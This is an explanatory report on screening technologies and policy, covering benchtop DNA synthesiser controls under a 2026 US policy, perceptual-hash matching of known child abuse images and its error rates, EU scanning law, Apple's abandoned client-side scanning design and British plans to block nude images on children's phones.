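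Screening on the machine itself avoids both problems. DNA companies have also used local matching to protect confidentiality. Epstein and colleagues describe Blackwatch, an early program that compared orders with its own database of dangerous pathogens, so that a company did not have to send a customer's confidential sequence to an outside database. Customers cannot tamper with a program that the DNA company runs, but a benchtop machine keeps the software and the blocklist in the customer's laboratory, where the owner might alter the software and study the blocklist. Both also go out of date. After the Paraphrase Project, DNA companies could patch their own software, but a machine that never goes online would keep the old version until somebody updated it.

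Vetting buyers allows the machine to work offline, but even with thorough vetting the manufacturer does not learn which sequences they later make. Buyers have to disclose who they are and why they want the machine. In its advice on the 2024 US framework, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asks manufacturers to verify both the individual customer and the institution, including whether the institution will help keep the machine in the hands of legitimate users. It also asks them to track legitimate use and to notice when a machine changes owner. This matters because a synthesiser can remain in use after the person who bought it has left the job.

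Some machines run only on their manufacturer's reagents, so the owner has to keep buying from the manufacturer. Johns Hopkins advises selling these reagents only to legitimate users. The manufacturer can tell from the orders roughly how much DNA a laboratory makes, but not which sequences. The machine works offline until the reagents run out. Restricting sales fails if the owner can get suitable reagents elsewhere, and it cannot stop a trusted customer from making a single dangerous sequence.

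Logging every sequence a synthesiser makes does not stop it from making dangerous ones, but the log helps investigators afterwards and may deter users who know about it. The machine can keep the log without a network connection. However, the log contains all of the laboratory's designs, so a company developing a drug would want to know who could read it. An owner who can change the machine's software may also be able to change the log.

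Network screening is the only one of these controls that restores an outsider's ability to examine every sequence before it is made. It is also the most intrusive, which helps explain why policy proposals keep including the other controls alongside it.

### The US policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, fifteen months after the deadline in the executive order that called for it. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on biological and nuclear threats, the policy requires people and institutions that receive federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another grant holder, to buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers".

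NTI reports a requirement that synthesisers run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. This goes well beyond the 2024 framework, whose provisions on synthesisers covered only their sale. The policy permits limited offline use, but only under conditions that NIST has verified. A generous offline allowance would help laboratories that keep their computers off the internet, but would also bring back some of the weaknesses of screening on the machine.

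A manufacturer doesn't have to write its own screening software. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a research-compliance training organisation, says that DNA providers, machine manufacturers and other vendors can meet the suppliers' duties individually or jointly. Suppliers must submit orders of 50 or more nucleotides (bases) to a verified screener, check who their customers are, report flagged orders to federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years. The screener can be a remote service, so the machine needs little computing power. This makes EFF's objection that a 3D printer's small processor could not run the check much weaker for DNA synthesisers.

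NIST will set the standards for screening, verify the screeners, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and run adversarial tests of screeners and suppliers. The health department, working with the Department of Agriculture, will publish the list of approved suppliers. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024) explains that under the 2024 framework, a manufacturer could simply attest that it complied, either on a public website or in a statement to the customer and the funding agency. The framework also called for manufacturers to take cybersecurity measures and report suspicious attempts to buy a machine.

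The government will phase in the requirements over 340 days, so they will be fully in force by about 11 October 2027. After that, NTI says, violations can lead to immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility for more. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

These penalties may protect the check better than any lock on the machine. A university that depends on federal grants has a strong reason to stop its staff from tampering with a synthesiser, if tampering counts as a violation. Nobody has comparable influence over a person with a 3D printer at home. The penalties also offer little protection against a privately funded synthesiser owner, who has no grant to lose.

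### Machines already in use

The policy appears not to cover existing machines. In 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says that it applies only to newly made synthesisers and that the many benchtop machines already in use could still be misused. According to the report, the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs. This fits NTI's description of the central rule, which governs what a grant holder buys and so would not cover a synthesiser the laboratory had already bought, for example in 2024.

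Trade-in offers would probably replace lower-risk machines first, because well-funded laboratories that want a newer model will accept them, while anyone who values an unscreened machine has reason to keep it. A manufacturer could update the software on old machines that connect to the internet, but owners might decline the update and some machines may not be able to run it.

Controlling reagent sales is a better way to regulate old machines, because their owners have to keep buying reagents. Under the Johns Hopkins advice on the 2024 framework, manufacturers should sell proprietary reagents only to legitimate users, even if nobody had vetted the user when they first obtained the machine. That framework is no longer in force, but a similar rule could cut off an illegitimate owner whose machine depends on one manufacturer's reagents, without anyone having to find or modify the machine. It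 would not add sequence screening to the old machines that legitimate laboratories keep using.

### Criticisms of the policy

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, welcomed the policy because it would make DNA harder to misuse, but according to 王 he found some of its key terms vague. He also objected to the 50-base minimum, since a person could assemble a dangerous sequence from shorter pieces bought from different suppliers. Benchtop machines are often used to make short strands, so if the minimum applies to their jobs as it does to orders, much of what they make would need no authorisation. Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio accept that shorter fragments are a problem and say they are supporting technical and policy work on screening them.

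Gronvall also objects more broadly that the policy concentrates on synthetic DNA and leaves open other ways of making a dangerous pathogen, some of which do not require synthesising it from scratch. She considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against a natural pandemic. The policy's supporters can agree with her, but her objection does limit how much safety anyone should expect from controlling synthesisers alone.

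Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary screening to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much in so little time. NTI shares this worry, quoting the policy's statement that NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". If NIST falls behind, manufacturers may have no verified screener to connect their machines to by the deadline.

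NTI's main criticism, which Esvelt shares, concerns buyers without federal funding. The policy says that agencies should implement it in a way that encourages screening of all orders, but NTI found no mechanism to enforce this. A supplier with both kinds of customer may screen everyone, because running two systems is a nuisance. One that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. For synthesisers the gap could be wider, since a manufacturer could in principle sell a model with screening to universities and one without it to everyone else.

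Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of companies supplying synthetic DNA or benchtop devices to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and they call the policy a big step towards that goal. They say the goal also requires securing benchtop machines, and that as far as they can tell "not a single person works on this full-time".

### Bills that would cover private buyers

In December 2006, the government's biosecurity advisory board recommended using federal money to make laboratories choose responsible suppliers, according to Epstein and colleagues. Only Congress can create a general duty that also covers buyers without grants, and two bipartisan bills are before it.

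Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. The bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to issue regulations on the security of DNA synthesis. Senator Cotton's office lists two DNA manufacturers that the bill would regulate, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, among its supporters. Both already pay for screening, so a law that made their cheaper competitors do the same would help them commercially as well as improve security.

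The House bill is H.R. 10197. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills into one law that applies to every DNA provider, reseller and benchtop manufacturer selling to American or foreign customers, regardless of who funds the buyer. The Commerce Department would have to issue binding rules within a year of enactment and review them every two years. NTI aims to have the law enacted early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

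A statute would also last longer than an executive policy, which a later president can revise. *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the American advocacy group ARI, argued that "policy whiplash" between administrations could weaken the market's incentive to adopt screening. The risk was already real, since a new president's executive order two months earlier had called for officials to revise or replace the 2024 framework. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* asks Congress to require both screening and records. Support has become broad, and the letter's signatories range from the chief executives of major AI laboratories to AI sceptics.

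### Britain and the European Union

Britain published voluntary screening guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a wider biotechnology law. The American policy is compulsory only for those who take federal research money.

In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026), a policy researcher at Johns Hopkins, suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want access to the American market. This partly answers Gronvall's complaint that the policy applies only in the United States. The argument is more convincing for a company that runs all its orders through one screening system than for a synthesiser manufacturer, which may be able to switch off screening on models it sells elsewhere.

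### Error rates on a machine

Laird and colleagues measured error rates, and Wheeler and colleagues found disagreements, by running screening software on prepared lists of sequences. Neither team tested a benchtop synthesiser. If a machine sends its jobs to the same service that a DNA company uses, with the same settings, the service should make the same errors on the same sequences. Screening software that runs inside the machine might do worse if the manufacturer shortened the database to fit or the owner had not updated it. Short strands are also harder to judge than the 200-base fragments in the NIST comparison.

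The six tools in that comparison wrongly flagged between 0% and 3.3% of harmless fragments. At those rates, a laboratory that made 1,000 harmless sequences a year would have up to about 33 jobs refused. A DNA company has staff who can clear a false alarm before the customer hears of it, but a laboratory's own synthesiser stops, and its owner has to wait for someone at the screening service to review the sequence.

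Screening correctly flags the work of a laboratory that has permission to study a dangerous virus, so the laboratory needs an exemption. Church's 2004 proposal included exemptions for approved users. A networked screening service could apply them by checking who owns the synthesiser, but it would also need a way to identify the person using the machine.

A test of a synthesiser would have to measure both screening accuracy and whether the machine refuses unauthorised jobs, including after its owner has had it for several years. The adversarial tests that NIST is due to run on screeners and suppliers could measure both if they include machines in ordinary laboratories.

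## Matching uploaded images against lists of known abuse material

Many online services compare the pictures that people upload with lists of known child sexual abuse images. Unlike a gun part or a synthetic gene screened before it is made, the picture already exists when the service checks it. The check cannot undo the abuse, but it can limit further copies by letting the service refuse to store or share the picture, and it can lead police to the person who uploaded it.

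A list is useful because people keep sharing the same pictures, according to *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a report on automated content analysis. Some circulate for years, and the sharing harms the victims again. Users also cannot remove the check, because it runs on the company's own server.

### Building the lists

The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) and its international counterpart, ICMEC, maintain databases of known abuse images. Analysts at such organisations decide whether pictures reported by companies, police or the public meet the legal definition of abuse material. They add a hash of each confirmed picture to a list. Companies can then compare uploads with the hashes without holding the pictures themselves. American companies must report any abuse material they find to NCMEC, which forwards the reports to police in the country concerned.

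The lists can contain mistakes. For example, an analyst might misjudge the age of a young adult, and every later copy of that picture would then match correctly but produce a false report. NCMEC has said that an outside firm audited its list in 2023 and confirmed 99.99% of the images and videos it reviewed. At that rate, a list of a million entries would contain about 100 mistakes, and any that were widely shared pictures could produce many false reports. According to the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), Google, Microsoft and LinkedIn also have analysts who review listed items or check the quality of existing hashes.

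### How PhotoDNA and PDQ compare pictures

Exact hashes miss resized or re-saved copies, so most services use perceptual hashes. The most common is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009 and licenses free of charge. Farid (2019) told a US congressional committee in *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers* that PhotoDNA had produced more than 95% of the nearly 18 million reports NCMEC received in 2018.

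Microsoft has never published the exact algorithm. In outline, the program turns a picture grey, divides it into squares and records the shading in each as numbers, which together take up 1,152 bits. Researchers usually measure the distance between two fingerprints x and y as

d(x, y) = √( Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² )

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the numbers in the same position.

Facebook's alternative, PDQ, is open source. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), an independent trial of the software, describes how PDQ shrinks a picture by averaging small areas and then measures how strongly each of 256 wave patterns, some broad and some fine, is present. It writes a 1 for each pattern that is stronger than the median and a 0 for the rest. The distance between two pictures is the number of digits that differ. A resized copy might differ from the original in 10 digits, for example, whereas two random strings would differ in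 about 128. PDQ also gives each picture a quality score, so that a service can ignore pictures too plain to have a useful fingerprint.

In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, cryptographers at KU Leuven, measured how many fewer copies PhotoDNA misses with a looser threshold and how many more false matches it makes. They used about 198,000 photographs of celebrities' faces because none of the organisations holding abuse images had agreed to help by the time they submitted their paper. They compared every picture with every other one and counted as errors different pictures that matched and pictures a person would consider the same that did not match.

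| Threshold | Pairs of different pictures that matched | Share of copies missed |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 | 24.1% |
| 175 | 32 | 17.8% |

Earlier researchers had recommended thresholds in this range, expecting no false matches and fewer than 1% of copies missed. Microsoft does not disclose the threshold it uses. This test probably exaggerates the number of false matches because front-facing portraits resemble each other more than most uploads do. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel accept that real abuse images might produce somewhat fewer errors. Other researchers have shown that people can alter pictures to evade perceptual hashes or trigger false matches, and that the hashes can reveal something about the original picture.

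### One error in 50 billion

Farid told Congress that PhotoDNA has "an expected error rate of approximately 1 in 50 billion". The European Commission repeats the figure and says it rests on testing, but cites only Farid's testimony, which describes no test. The figure seems to have started as a target. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel trace it to 2008, when Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid listed what any detection technology would have to achieve. SafeToNet Foundation's *Digital Crime Scenes* (2021), an interview with Farid, also lists it as a requirement, along with classifying at least 99% of abuse images correctly.

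ICMEC puts PhotoDNA's chance of a false match at 1 in 10 billion. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* mentions an NCMEC study with claimed rates of less than 1 in a trillion for false matches and under 2% for missed abuse images, but advises caution because little information about the study is available. Organisations that use PhotoDNA have done most of the evaluations of it and have not published them.

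It is also unclear what the 50 billion counts. It could mean comparisons between two pictures or it could mean uploads, and a service compares each upload with every entry on its list. If p is the chance that two different pictures match and the list has L entries, the chance that a harmless upload matches something is about

f ≈ L · p

as long as the result is small. The Leuven photographs form about 20 billion pairs, and at a threshold of 150 one pair matched falsely, so p was about 1 in 20 billion. This does not contradict Farid's figure if the figure refers to comparisons. A program with a true rate of 1 in 50 billion comparisons would still produce at least one false match in such a test about a third of the time.

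The 2008 requirement of 1 in 50 billion, however, was for misclassifying an image. With a million entries on the list, the same p gives a false match for about one upload in 20,000, which is far worse. At a threshold of 175, the rate is about one in 600. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel are therefore right that PhotoDNA misses the target on pictures like theirs.

These rates probably do not apply to ordinary uploads. Microsoft told the European Commission that it processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as abuse material. At one false match in 20,000, it would also have had about 480,000 false matches. Either ordinary uploads produce false matches much less often than celebrity portraits, or Microsoft uses stricter settings, or its reviewers discard many flags. Microsoft said it did not have enough data to calculate an error rate.

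### What happens to the flags

The false match rate is easily confused with the share of list entries that are wrong and the share of reports that police find not criminal. If PhotoDNA matches a beach photograph with an unrelated abuse image, the algorithm has made an error. If it matches a photograph with an identical one that an analyst wrongly listed, the algorithm has worked correctly and the error is in the list. Police may also receive a correctly matched picture and decide that nobody has committed a crime under their country's law.

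The companies' own figures mix the first two kinds of error and use different denominators. The table gives the 2024 figures from the Commission's report, and adds the share of NCMEC reports that Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, the BKA, considered irrelevant under German criminal law.

| What they counted | Number | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: flagged items that human reviewers did not confirm | 10 | 1,834 items flagged by hash matching | 0.54% |
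| Meta: items restored after users appealed | About 1,800 | About 1.5 million items it acted on | 0.12% |
| BKA: reports with no criminal relevance | About 99,400 | 205,728 reports from NCMEC | 48% |

Google's figure is the most informative about matching because people checked what the software had flagged. It implies a precision of more than 99%, but it covers only material Google reported under the EU rules, and the number of flags is small. In 2023 Google's reviewers rejected 18 of 1,576 flags, or 1.14%, so the apparent improvement comes from eight fewer mistakes.

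Meta's figure counts only the errors that users successfully appealed. Users appealed against Meta's decisions on about 76,900 items in 2024, and Meta reversed roughly one in 43 of those decisions. Some people whose pictures Meta wrongly removed may not have appealed. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel say that Meta's 0.12% is in line with their own estimates, but they estimated the share of all pictures in a collection that falsely match another, while Meta's figure is the share of items it acted on that it later restored. The restored items would be a far smaller share of everything that people upload to Meta's services.

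The German figure, about a hundred times higher than Google's, reflects more than the software's errors, though opponents of scanning sometimes treat it as the error rate. A report to the police may start with a match with a list, a user's complaint, a classifier or a suspicious conversation. American companies report what American law covers, and other countries define the offences differently. Sweden told the European Commission that not all the reports it receives describe crimes under Swedish law, and that several reports may concern the same user. Police still have to deal with every report, so the figure is a fair measure of how much of that work leads nowhere, and of how many people companies report to the police when there was no crime.

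Danish police received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 investigations. One investigation can cover several reports, and some reports may contain too little information to act on, so the difference between the two figures is not a count of false reports.

Most countries could not tell the European Commission how many children they had identified or offenders they had convicted because of the companies' reports. Sweden was an exception, and counted 14 convictions in 2024, down from 95 in 2023. The Commission concluded that the data were insufficient to settle whether voluntary scanning is proportionate, but that there were "no indications" that it is disproportionate. Because the records are so incomplete, the lack of such indications is weak evidence in favour of scanning.

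### Classifiers for new images

A hash list cannot catch an image that nobody has reported before, such as a new photograph or one made with an AI image generator. Some services therefore also use classifiers. Google and Yubo, a French social app, told the Commission that they use them to look for new abuse images. Yubo also looks for grooming, when an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes. In 2024 Yubo's moderators took no action on 13% of the cases its software flagged, down from 20% in 2023. The 2024 rate is about 24 times Google's rate for hash matching, although part of the difference comes from grooming, which is harder to judge than a picture.

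In 2019 Farid doubted that AI could do this work and cited a Facebook system that could tell broccoli from marijuana only 91% of the time. Image classifiers have improved greatly since then. Thorn, an American non-profit that develops detection software, says its classifier can reach a precision of 99%, which the European Commission equates with a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

Those two numbers can both be true only if at least 9% of the pictures in the test were abuse material. In 2024, Microsoft identified about 2.7 in every million items as abuse material. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1% of 9.6 billion items would raise 9.6 million false alarms a year, and even if it caught all the abuse material that Microsoft identified, only about 0.3% of its flags would be correct. The true share of abuse material must be somewhat higher, because Microsoft does not find everything, but it would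 have to be hundreds of times higher before most flags were correct. A service can reduce false alarms by setting a stricter threshold, as Thorn's customers can, but the classifier will then miss more abuse material.

A classifier also has to judge harmless pictures of naked children, which hash matching ignores unless they resemble something on the list. The best-known case involves a San Francisco father whom Kashmir Hill identified only as Mark in *The New York Times* in August 2022. In February 2021 Mark's young son had a painful swelling in his genital area. A nurse asked the family to send photographs before a video appointment, and Mark took them with his phone, which automatically copied them to his Google account. The doctor prescribed antibiotics and the boy recovered.

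Two days after Mark took the pictures, Google disabled his account for "harmful content". The pictures were new, so they could not have been on any list. Google's classifier flagged them, and a human reviewer at Google confirmed its decision. Google then searched the rest of the account, found a video of a child in bed with an unclothed woman that it also considered a problem, and reported Mark to NCMEC. Mark lost his email, his contacts and years of family photographs. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his mobile provider, and without the number and the email address he could not get into some of his other accounts.

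Mark explained the medical reason for the photographs in an appeal, but Google refused to restore his account and did not say why. The San Francisco police searched his data and concluded that no crime had occurred. He sent Google the police report, but the company still refused. Google told the newspaper that it stood by its decision and that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs.

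In Mark's case, the human reviewer made the same mistake as the software, although companies often present human review as the remedy for false alarms. Both had access only to the picture, and the evidence that it was innocent was in the family's messages to the doctor. Google closed Mark's account before asking him anything, whereas DNA companies ask the customer about a flagged order before they decide. Nobody knows how common such cases are, because companies calculating their error rates usually count a picture as abuse material once a reviewer has confirmed it.

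### Voluntary scanning in the EU

European law protects the confidentiality of private messages, so a messaging service needs a legal exception before it can scan them for abuse material. The EU first granted a temporary exception in 2021. On 26 March 2026, the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it, according to its *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). The exception expired on 3 April.

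The gap lasted almost four months. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026) records that member states approved a replacement on 23 July. Under the adopted text (Council of the European Union, 2026), services may again scan messages for known images, new images and grooming until 3 April 2028. A person must confirm any new image or suspected grooming before the service reports it, but the text does not require this for known images. Users can complain to the company and go to court. A person reviewed Mark's case too, so the right to go to court might have helped him more than required human confirmation.

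The regulation excludes end-to-end encrypted messages and so exempts apps such as WhatsApp and Signal (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026). Only the sender and recipient can read these messages, so a company's server cannot match the pictures in them. NCMEC reports about the EU fell from 1.34 million in 2023 to 0.95 million in 2024, and NCMEC attributes part of a similar worldwide fall to services adopting this kind of encryption.

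The EU is still negotiating permanent rules. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a summary by the digital-rights site anoni.net, cites a German diplomatic cable of 18 November saying that at least nine countries want services to be able to look for known images, new images and grooming. Some other countries would allow scanning only for known images. Parliament wants scanning to target particular users and require a judge's permission, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026). Limiting scanning to known images would avoid most of the false alarms that classifiers cause, but it would miss new images, which are the most likely to show a child whom police could still rescue.

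The negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law as well, but that agreement now looks less secure. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that Ireland, which chairs the member states' side of the talks, has proposed removing the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow services to check pictures on the user's phone before encrypting them. The member states' ambassadors discussed the law on 2 December, and the final round of talks is due on 8 December, with important points still unresolved. If the talks fail, the temporary rules will continue to apply until April 2028.

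## Image checks that run on the owner's phone

When people send pictures with end-to-end encryption, the phone at each end still has the unencrypted picture. Software on the phone could therefore check every picture and leave the encryption intact. Security researchers call this client-side scanning. Apple announced the best-documented design in August 2021 but never released it. The design was meant to find known abuse images among the photos that customers uploaded to iCloud Photos, Apple's online storage, without giving Apple access to the rest of a customer's library.

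### How Apple's plan would have worked

Suppose a customer takes a photo with iCloud Photos switched on. Before uploading it, the phone computes a perceptual hash using NeuralHash, a function Apple developed. The phone then compares this hash with an encrypted list of hashes of known abuse images, which Apple has built into the operating system.

Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) describes the comparison as "private set intersection", a cryptographic method that hides the result from the phone and its owner. The phone puts the photo's hash and a low-resolution copy into an encrypted "safety voucher" and uploads it with the photo. Apple's server can remove the outer layer of encryption only if the photo matches the list, and the inner layer only if the account has enough matches.

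The inner layer depends on threshold secret sharing, which splits a key into many shares. In Apple's example, any ten of a thousand shares can rebuild the key, but nine reveal nothing about it. A common method encodes the key in a curve. For a threshold of two, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is a point on the line. Countless lines pass through one point, so a single share is useless, but two points determine the line. A higher threshold uses a curve that takes more points to determine.

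Apple planned an initial threshold of 30 matching photos. The phone would also upload dummy vouchers so that Apple could not count an account's matches before the account reached the threshold. Once it did, Apple could open only the matching vouchers. A second, independent perceptual hash would check the low-resolution copies on the server, and then an employee would look at them. If the employee confirmed that they showed abuse, Apple would close the account and report it to NCMEC.

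Checking images on the phone would have revealed much less to Apple than scanning them on a server, where the company has access to every picture. But Apple would never have noticed a customer with only a few known abuse images, or one with any number of new ones. Apple gave no estimate of how much abuse material the system would miss.

### Why Apple required 30 matches

Apple (2021) published its error rates in a separate security review. It compared 100 million harmless photographs with NCMEC's list and found three false matches. It found none in a set of about 500,000 adult pornographic images. These figures are clearer than the one usually given for PhotoDNA because Apple counted false matches per photograph and compared each photograph with the whole list.

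To be cautious, Apple assumed a false-match rate of one in a million photos, about 33 times the rate it had measured. It promised that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion. If an account holds n harmless photos, each with the same chance p of a false match, and the matches are independent, the chance of at least t false matches is

P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

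This is the same kind of sum as the one for accidental DNA matches, here running from k = t to k = n. The table gives the results for a library of 100,000 photos at Apple's assumed rate.

| Matches required | Chance of wrongly flagging the account |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 210 |
| 3 | 1 in 6,500 |
| 5 | 1 in 13 million |
| 10 | 1 in 40 quadrillion |
| 30 | Less than 1 in 10⁶² |

Such a library would contain 0.1 false matches on average, so one is fairly likely, but each additional match is another unlikely coincidence. A threshold of eight matches would have kept Apple's promise for this customer. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* explains that Apple chose 30 because it assumed a library bigger than any existing user's. The formula gives a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching 30 false matches in a library of nearly 6 million photos.

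People's photos are not independent, though. Someone might take 30 almost identical pictures of a birthday cake, and a perceptual hash is designed to give such pictures the same fingerprint. If one of them falsely matches the list, the others probably will too. In the extreme case, a library of 100,000 photos might consist of about 3,300 bursts of 30 pictures each. The chance that at least one whole burst falsely matches is then about 1 in 300. Counting all the matches with one list entry as a single match would prevent this failure.

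The false-match rate may also vary between customers. Open Privacy, a Canadian research group, objected that nobody outside Apple knew what the test photos showed, and that the hash might not work equally well on all kinds of image. By the rule of three, finding no false matches in 500,000 adult images is compatible with a rate of up to six in a million, six times Apple's supposed worst case. But a high threshold protects well against this. Even if a customer's photos matched at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a library of 100,000 would have only about a 1 in 4 million chance of reaching 30 matches, provided the matches were still independent. Near-duplicates are therefore a more serious problem for Apple's calculation than unusual photo collections.

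### Unrelated images with the same hash

Later in August 2021, programmers extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's operating system. Within about a day, others had published two unrelated images with the same hash. Apple told Vice that the extracted version was generic, not the final one it would use for iCloud Photos. Apple also pointed to the second hash on its servers, which outsiders could not examine.

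Apple's measured error rate describes accidental matches, and this one was deliberate, so the finding did not contradict it. But the binomial calculation is irrelevant if someone can produce such matches repeatedly. An attacker would still have had difficulty getting an innocent customer reported. They would have needed to put at least 30 such pictures in the customer's library, match them to entries on an encrypted list, get them past the second hash and convince a human reviewer that they showed abuse.

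The episode also showed a disadvantage of running the check on the phone, where people looking for weaknesses can inspect the code. Apple had wanted researchers to inspect it to confirm that it did what the company claimed. Outsiders were studying NeuralHash within two weeks of Apple's announcement, whereas Microsoft has kept the exact PhotoDNA algorithm unpublished for years.

### The argument over the list

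Most of the opposition concerned what else Apple might be made to search for. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021), by fourteen computer scientists, including several pioneers of modern cryptography, argued that only policy decisions would stop governments from extending the search to other material. The paper predicted "enormous pressure to expand its scope" and noted that the European Union was already discussing terrorism and organised crime as targets. An ordinary software update could extend the scanning from photos to text, voice and video.

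They also objected to searching everyone's devices. They considered this a form of bulk interception and thought countries that prohibit bulk interception should prohibit it too. Criminals, hostile states or abusive partners could also misuse software that searches private files. They concluded that no design would substantially help the police without putting law-abiding people at undue risk.

Apple had planned some safeguards against governments adding other images to the list. It would contain only hashes supplied independently by at least two child-safety organisations in countries with different governments. Every iPhone would have the same list, and owners could check its fingerprint against one that Apple published. If a government did get a political image onto the list, Apple expected its reviewers to see that the image did not show child abuse and report nobody. The company promised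 to refuse any request to add other material.

These are good protections against secret additions to the list. They are much weaker against a law that openly orders Apple to change its rules, because a promise to refuse cannot override a law. For example, in a later dispute with Britain, Apple did not build the back door the government wanted, but instead stopped offering new British customers its strongest iCloud encryption in early 2025, according to Bergmann (2026), in *Großbritannien*.

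The main argument for scanning on devices is that the realistic alternatives may be worse. Companies that encrypt everything and check nothing let people share known abuse images freely, while companies that scan on their servers need access to everyone's pictures. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials in British intelligence, argued in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022) that client-side scanning could be made safe in many situations. Apple could also argue that it already controls the iPhone's software, so a government could order it to write a scanner from scratch. That is true, but Apple would find it harder to refuse to add an entry to a working system than to refuse to build one.

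The design checked only photos being uploaded to iCloud. This made it less intrusive, but any customer could avoid the check by switching off iCloud Photos, including people who knew they had something to hide.

Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, when it told *Wired* that companies could protect children without combing through personal data. It gave fuller reasons in a 2023 letter to a child-safety group, writing that scanning everyone's private iCloud files would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to bulk surveillance. Abelson and colleagues had made much the same argument.

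### Checks that serve, restrain or report the owner

Abelson and colleagues contrast client-side scanning with antivirus software, which also searches everything on a device but does so to protect its user. Where a check runs matters less than what happens after a match. The owner wants antivirus software to work and can remove it. Photoshop's banknote detector refuses to process an image of a banknote but doesn't report the owner to anyone. Apple's photo matching would have reported the owner to an outside organisation.

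The harm from a false alarm depends on whether the check warns, blocks or reports. A person can ignore a mistaken warning, but a mistaken block stops them from using the picture. A mistaken report can lead to a police investigation, as it did for the San Francisco father whom Google reported. A check that reports people therefore needs a far lower false-positive rate than one that only warns them.

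Apple's nudity warnings, announced together with the photo matching, were closer to antivirus software. In the 2021 design, parents could switch on a classifier in a child's Messages app. If someone sent the child a sexually explicit picture, the app would blur it and ask whether the child wanted to look. It would give a similar warning before the child sent one. The classifier ran entirely on the phone, and Apple learned nothing about the pictures or the warnings. Teenagers could switch the feature off.

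Under Apple's original design, the phone could notify the parents if a child under 13 went past both warnings. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* warned that messages about gender or sexuality might trigger more alerts, which could expose LGBTQ+ children to abuse from their parents. Apple removed the notification before it released the warnings in December 2021.

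Apple's two 2021 documents give no error rate for the nudity classifier, although they give several for NeuralHash. Harmless pictures of swimwear, works of art and medical photographs can resemble the images the classifier is meant to detect. According to Apple, if the classifier flags a harmless picture by mistake, a child who chooses to proceed sees that picture and little else happens. This is a reasonable argument for a warning that the child can dismiss, but not for a filter that nobody in the family can override.

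The warnings have since become stricter. Bergmann reports that in iOS 27, the current version of the iPhone's operating system, they are on automatically for all accounts belonging to under-18s. In *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online* (2026), Britain's culture secretary described Apple's protections as preventing children from receiving or sharing nude images in iMessage and FaceTime. Adults can switch on a similar warning for themselves.

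Parents can also buy a phone designed to block nude images. The Finnish company HMD has sold one in Britain, the Fuse, since August 2025. Its software, from the British firm SafeToNet, is meant to stop a child from filming, sending or viewing nude images in any app, and the child cannot remove it. This check is easier to enforce than gun detection in a 3D printer because the phone's owner is usually a parent who bought it for the filter and wants the filter to stay on.

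### Britain's plans for compulsory blocking

The British government wants to make this kind of blocking standard. In *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images*, it told Apple and Google on 8 June 2026 to detect and block nude images on children's phones and tablets, and gave them three months to produce plans. On 8 September Nandy told Parliament that the companies had made significant commitments but that these did not "meet the scale of this crisis". She promised a law but gave no date.

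Neither iOS nor Android blocked the taking or sending of nude images across the whole device at the time of a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids*. *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026), an announcement from the UK culture department (DCMS), describes a planned law that would require phones to block nude images in the camera and in every app by default. Only an adult who passed an age check could turn the filter off. The government says it will reconsider whether it needs the law if companies introduce the protection themselves.

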